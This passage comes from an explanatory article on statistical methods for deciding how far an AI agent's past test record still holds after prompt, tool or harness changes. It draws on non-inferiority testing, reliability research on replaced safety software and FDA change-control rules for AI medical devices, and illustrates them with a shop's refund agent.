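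Suppose 20% of requests take more than ten steps, and the shop wants to claim at most one wrong refund in 1,000 requests, or 0.1%. The old record still shows that wrong refunds in short runs make up at most 0.03% of all requests. That leaves 0.07% for the long runs, which is 0.35% of the long runs themselves. Supporting that bound takes about 860 clean long runs. (Adding two 95% bounds can reduce the overall confidence to 90%.)

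Waiting for 860 long runs in live traffic would take about 4,300 requests, more than the 3,000 needed for a complete restart. Keeping the record for short runs therefore saves effort only if the team deliberately creates long test runs. The second policy could fail badly, because a suite of short tasks would never trigger the pruning rule.

The last edit adds a tool that pays customers compensation for late parcels. The incumbent had no such tool, so its 10,000 runs provide no evidence about wrong compensation payments. The runs still provide some evidence about refunds, but less than before, because the model might now pay compensation to someone who should have had a refund. New golden tasks help, but the people who write them will mostly test the mistakes they thought of when they designed the tool, so the count for compensation payments has to restart.

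### Non-inferiority tests

An ordinary comparison looks for evidence that the candidate is worse, so a small test usually finds none. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Drug researchers use it when a new treatment has some other advantage, such as a lower price, and they need to show that it isn't much less effective. For an agent, the procedure is:

1. Before the test, choose the largest acceptable loss, called the margin.
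2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on comparable requests.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the loss, which is the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors for a one-sided 5% error.
4. Accept the candidate only if this bound is below the margin.

If both configurations really succeed 95% of the time and the margin is two points, the number of runs of each for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

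With 1,470 runs of each and an incumbent at 95%, the results might be:

| Candidate's success rate | Observed loss | Upper bound on the loss | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 points | 1.3 points | Yes |
| 94.5% | 0.5 points | 1.9 points | Yes |
| 94% | 1 point | 2.4 points | No |

The difference in the last row would not be significant in an ordinary test, but the team still can't rule out a loss of more than two points, so the candidate has to wait for more runs or a revision. With only 50 runs of each version, even identical results would rule out only losses larger than about seven points.

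Bhardwaj's rule passes a candidate if the test has enough power and finds no significant difference. This is close to a non-inferiority test but more lenient. Suppose the smallest drop that matters is two points and the team runs each configuration 1,740 times, enough for 80% power. A candidate at 93.8% would pass against an incumbent at 95%, even though the upper bound on the loss is 2.5 points, which exceeds the two-point threshold.

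The choice of margin is a business decision. A margin of two points allows 200 more failed requests a week at this shop, which may be acceptable if the edit halves the cost of each run, but not if it brings no benefit. Testing for a margin of one point would take about 5,870 runs of each configuration. The team has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always find one that the candidate meets.

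### Ten acceptable losses in a row

If the team compares each candidate only with its predecessor, acceptable losses can add up. With a limit of two points per release, ten releases that each lose just under that would lower the success rate from 95% to about 75% without breaking the limit.

This extreme case is unlikely with 1,470 runs of each configuration, since a candidate that is 1.9 points worse passes only about 6% of the time. But a candidate that is one point worse passes about a third of the time with 1,470 runs and about 80% of the time with 6,400, because a larger test can show more clearly that the loss is below two points. Ten one-point losses would take the agent from 95% to 85%.

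A fixed baseline prevents most of this. Suppose the shop keeps its January configuration as the baseline and requires every candidate to be within two points of it. The first release, at 93.1%, might pass. A second candidate that loses another 1.9 points would be 3.8 points below the baseline and would almost certainly fail. Repeated attempts are still a risk. If ten candidates are each exactly two points worse than the baseline, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

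The team has to rerun the January configuration alongside each candidate, which is possible only while the provider still offers the old model. A fixed baseline can also become too easy to meet. If the agent improves to 98%, a later candidate could fall back to 93% and still pass the comparison with January. The team can avoid this by comparing each candidate with both its predecessor and the baseline, and by raising the baseline once a test has confirmed an improvement.

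### Giving old runs a lower weight

A non-inferiority test can protect an ordinary success rate, but comparing two rates of 1 in 1,000 takes far too many runs. For rare failures, the team can instead count each old run as a fraction of a new one:

effective runs = weight × old runs + new runs

With a weight of 0.2, the 10,000 clean old runs count as 2,000. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, so the team needs 1,000 new ones. Other weights give quite different answers:

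| Weight | Old runs count as | New clean runs for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 0 |

The weight of 0.2 is a judgement that cannot be checked against the 10,000 old runs. Raising it to 0.3 would remove the need for any new tests. With 100,000 old runs, a weight of 0.03 would do the same. A sensible safeguard is to cap the old record's contribution, for example at two thirds of the runs the bound requires.

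Discounting also gives the old record less weight without allowing for the possibility that its success rate is now wrong. At a weight of 0.2, the earlier record of 950 successes in 1,000 runs counts as 190 in 200. The range of plausible success rates widens to between 91% and 97%, but the estimate is still 95%. If the edit has lowered the true rate to 90% and 180 of 200 new runs succeed, the combined estimate is 92.5%, which is too high.

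Past releases can help to calibrate the weight. Suppose the team has records of 20 earlier prompt edits, with 1,000 runs before and after each, and the changes in the measured success rate have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. At a 95% success rate, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.97 points. The true changes therefore have a standard deviation of about

τ = √(1.4² − 0.97²) ≈ 1 point

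If this edit is like the earlier ones, n old runs are worth

p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)/n + τ²]

new runs, where p is the success rate and τ is written as 0.01. For n = 10,000 this gives about 450 runs, a weight of 0.045. For n = 1,000 it gives about 320, a weight of 0.32. However large the old record is, it can't be worth more than 475 new runs, because it can't reveal how much this particular edit changed the agent. If past edits had typically changed the rate by only 0.2 points, the 10,000 runs would be worth about 5,400. A single weight for "all prompt edits" is therefore too crude, since the right weight also depends on the size of the record.

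This calculation works for ordinary success rates but not for rare failures, which would seldom appear in 1,000 runs before and after an edit. For those, the team can count how many earlier edits of the same kind introduced a serious fault. If none of 20 did, the true share could still be as high as 14%. The count should include edits that the checks blocked, or the history will look safer than it was. A new team has no such history and can use Ben Sghaier and colleagues' ranking of risky components only as a rough starting point.

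### The probability that a change is harmful

A mixture model represents the possibility that a single weight leaves out. It assumes that the edit is either harmless, in which case the whole old record still applies, or harmful, in which case the candidate has a new failure rate. Suppose 5% of edits like this one are harmful. After n clean runs, the probability that this edit is harmful is

0.05 × (1 − q)ⁿ / [0.05 × (1 − q)ⁿ + 0.95]

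where q is the failure rate that a harmful edit causes. For simplicity, a harmless edit here causes no failures.

| Clean new runs | Probability of harm if q = 1% | Probability of harm if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.001% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | 0.3% |

Three hundred clean runs are strong evidence against a failure that happens once in 100 runs but weak evidence against one that happens once in 1,000, because an agent with the rarer fault has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without showing it. The team therefore has to specify the kind of harm it is concerned about before it can judge how reassuring a clean test is.

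Suppose the incumbent already fails once in 10,000 runs, so a failure doesn't prove that the edit was harmful. If one of the 300 new runs fails, the probability of harm still rises from 5% to about 21% with q = 1%, and to about 29% with q = 0.1%. The team should then investigate that run before collecting more.

The 5% is also a judgement, though past releases can inform it. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of edits are harmful requires 59 earlier edits, none of them harmful. Runs that can't trigger the fault leave the probability of harm at 5%. For example, short runs can't trigger a fault that requires an hour of idle time.

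### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

A team may have good reason to believe that a candidate is an improvement, for instance because the edit adds a check before each refund. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study this situation for safety equipment, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The operator knows the old version well and has some confidence, c, that the new version's probability of failure is no higher than the old version's.

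Assessors rarely know enough to specify a full probability distribution for both versions. Littlewood and colleagues therefore ask them only for a few beliefs they can defend, such as c and a limit on the old version's failure rate. The method then finds, among all the distributions that fit those beliefs, the one with the highest expected failure rate after the tests.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new version is 11%, because the remaining doubt includes the possibility that it always fails. Ten tests without a failure reduce the rate to 0.51%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. After that, more tests hardly help. The rate never goes below 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs allow for an old version with a failure rate of exactly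 1 in 1,000 and a new version that is exactly as good.

To get below that floor, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old version is much better than the limit, or even free of faults. That may be reasonable for a small shutdown program, but for an agent whose output varies between runs, it is reasonable only for fixed restrictions, such as a database account that can't delete tables.

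In the study's most surprising result, Littlewood and colleagues prove that it can be optimistic to assume a new version is only as good as the old one, even when the assessor is certain that it is no worse. Under this assumption, the assessor would take the probability distribution for the old version's failure rate and update it with the new version's clean tests.

Suppose the old agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. If the new agent has the same failure rate, 300 clean runs almost rule out 1% and lower the expected failure rate to 0.058%.

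Now suppose the edit would have improved a bad agent but made no difference to a good one, so the new agent's failure rate is either 0.3% or 0.01%. The new agent can't be worse than the old one, but 300 clean runs are now weaker evidence that its failure rate is the lower of the two. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time has a 41% chance of completing 300 clean runs, compared with 5% for one that fails 1% of the time. After the clean test, the new agent's expected failure rate is 0.096%.

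The gap grows with the amount of testing. In one of the paper's examples, the old version fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. The middle column is derived from that example's distribution, and the last column gives the paper's worst case.

| Clean tests of the new version | Expected failures per million, using the old distribution | Expected failures per million, worst case |
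|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

Even if the shop is certain that a change improved the agent, it can't safely give the old record full weight. With a few hundred new runs, the error is usually small, but a team that claims very low failure rates could be wrong by a factor of three.

Lower confidence in the new version means more testing. With c at 90%, the paper's method needs 100,000 failure-free tests to support an expected failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. A standard calculation that ignores the old version needs about 40,400 to claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. The first claim is about an average and the second about an upper bound, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a worst-case analysis with modest confidence in the new version may save no testing.

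Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has assigned a number to c. They suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for a bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. An added safety check justifies a higher value for the failures it targets. But a check that stops double refunds might also block legitimate ones, so the team would need a separate value for each kind of failure.

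The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance component from Ariane 4, but the assumption that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it was wrong. If the shop starts using its unchanged agent in another country, the old record needs the same scrutiny as it would after an edit to the agent.

The paper's calculations also assume that tests are independent and represent real use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops conservative bounds that don't require independence. These bounds would suit agents better, since agents' runs often aren't independent.

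### Rules for safety equipment and medical devices

Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, allow proven-in-use arguments, which treat a component's past operation as evidence that it will be reliable in its next use. Such an argument generally requires an unchanged component and operating conditions comparable to the earlier ones. A harness edit violates the first requirement, and a change in customers' requests violates the second.

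IEC 61508 relies on more than operating history. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing when developers validate software for the most demanding safety level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and colleagues note that French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as it was before.

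The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more detailed rules for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer must generally submit a change for review if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes another route. The manufacturer submits a plan together with the device, and once FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. The plan has three parts:

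- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Under FDA's 2024 guidance, the protocol has to state the acceptance criteria in advance, and a modified device that misses them departs from the plan. The manufacturer also needs test data independent of the data it used to build the model. FDA recommends only a "limited number" of modifications per plan, as FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) points out. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that some modifications still require a new submission.

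This resembles the policy of keeping the record if the checks pass, except that the manufacturer can't adjust the checks to suit a particular change and an outsider has reviewed them. A software team could do something similar by listing the prompt edits it considers routine, with a margin and a number of runs for each, and having someone from another team approve the list. The new compensation tool wouldn't be covered by any such list and would need its own review.

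FDA also uses a fixed baseline. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the reference only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A series of planned changes therefore can't lower the standard for the next device without a review.

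These rules suit devices with a narrow purpose better than agents. Zhou (2026) observes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that new prompts or retrieval methods can alter a regulated product's behaviour without a visible change to its code, and that the product may then need a new assessment. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices built with generative AI. It lists prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and orchestration logic among the things that may change after release, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). These make up much of a harness.

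The discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to set the level of scrutiny by the device's clinical significance and autonomy. FDA says on the page for its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that the agency is collecting comments until 19 October 2026.

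### An illustrative decision table

The shop could combine these methods in a table that it agrees on before anyone proposes an edit. The numbers below are illustrative, and another team would need its own.

The shop tolerates an expected loss of 4p each time a failure is possible, which determines the failure rate it can accept. A wrong refund costs £40 on average, so the shop can tolerate one in 1,000. Wrong compensation can cost £400, so the limit is one in 10,000. Losing the order history would cost £200,000, so the limit is one in five million. The old record has 10,000 clean runs, and every edit needs at least 300 new clean runs.

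| Change | Tolerated failure rate | Weight of the old record | Fresh clean runs | Limits until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction with the same meaning | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | Only 5% of customers get the candidate |
| New wording for the refund tool's description | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | The shop also holds each refund for an hour |
| Rule that drops tool results after ten steps | 1 in 1,000 | 1 for short runs, 0 for long ones | 860 long runs | A person approves refunds in long runs |
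| Tool that pays up to £400 in compensation | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 uses of the tool | A person approves every payment |
| Tool that can delete the order history | 1 in 5 million | 0 | 15 million uses | The agent can only propose a deletion |

The table covers serious failures. To protect the ordinary success rate, the shop could run one non-inferiority test a month, comparing the current configuration, with all its recent edits, against the January baseline. With 1,470 runs of each configuration at $1.94 a run, each test would cost about $5,700.

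Runs with human approval count as fresh evidence if the shop records what the agent proposed. A wrong payment that a reviewer stops still counts as a failure. The agent must also propose payments the same way it would without a reviewer. If the prompt includes a line saying that someone will check the model's work, removing that line later is another harness change.

The agent has no realistic way to reach full autonomy in the last row, so that restriction is permanent. The compensation tool is less clear, because if 500 requests a week involve compensation, collecting 30,000 clean uses would take more than a year. The shop can shorten this by reducing the possible damage. If it limits each payment that the agent makes alone to £40, a wrong payment costs no more than a typical wrong refund, and the tolerated rate becomes one in 1,000. The agent could then make small payments without approval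 after 3,000 clean uses, or about six weeks, while a person continues to approve larger ones.
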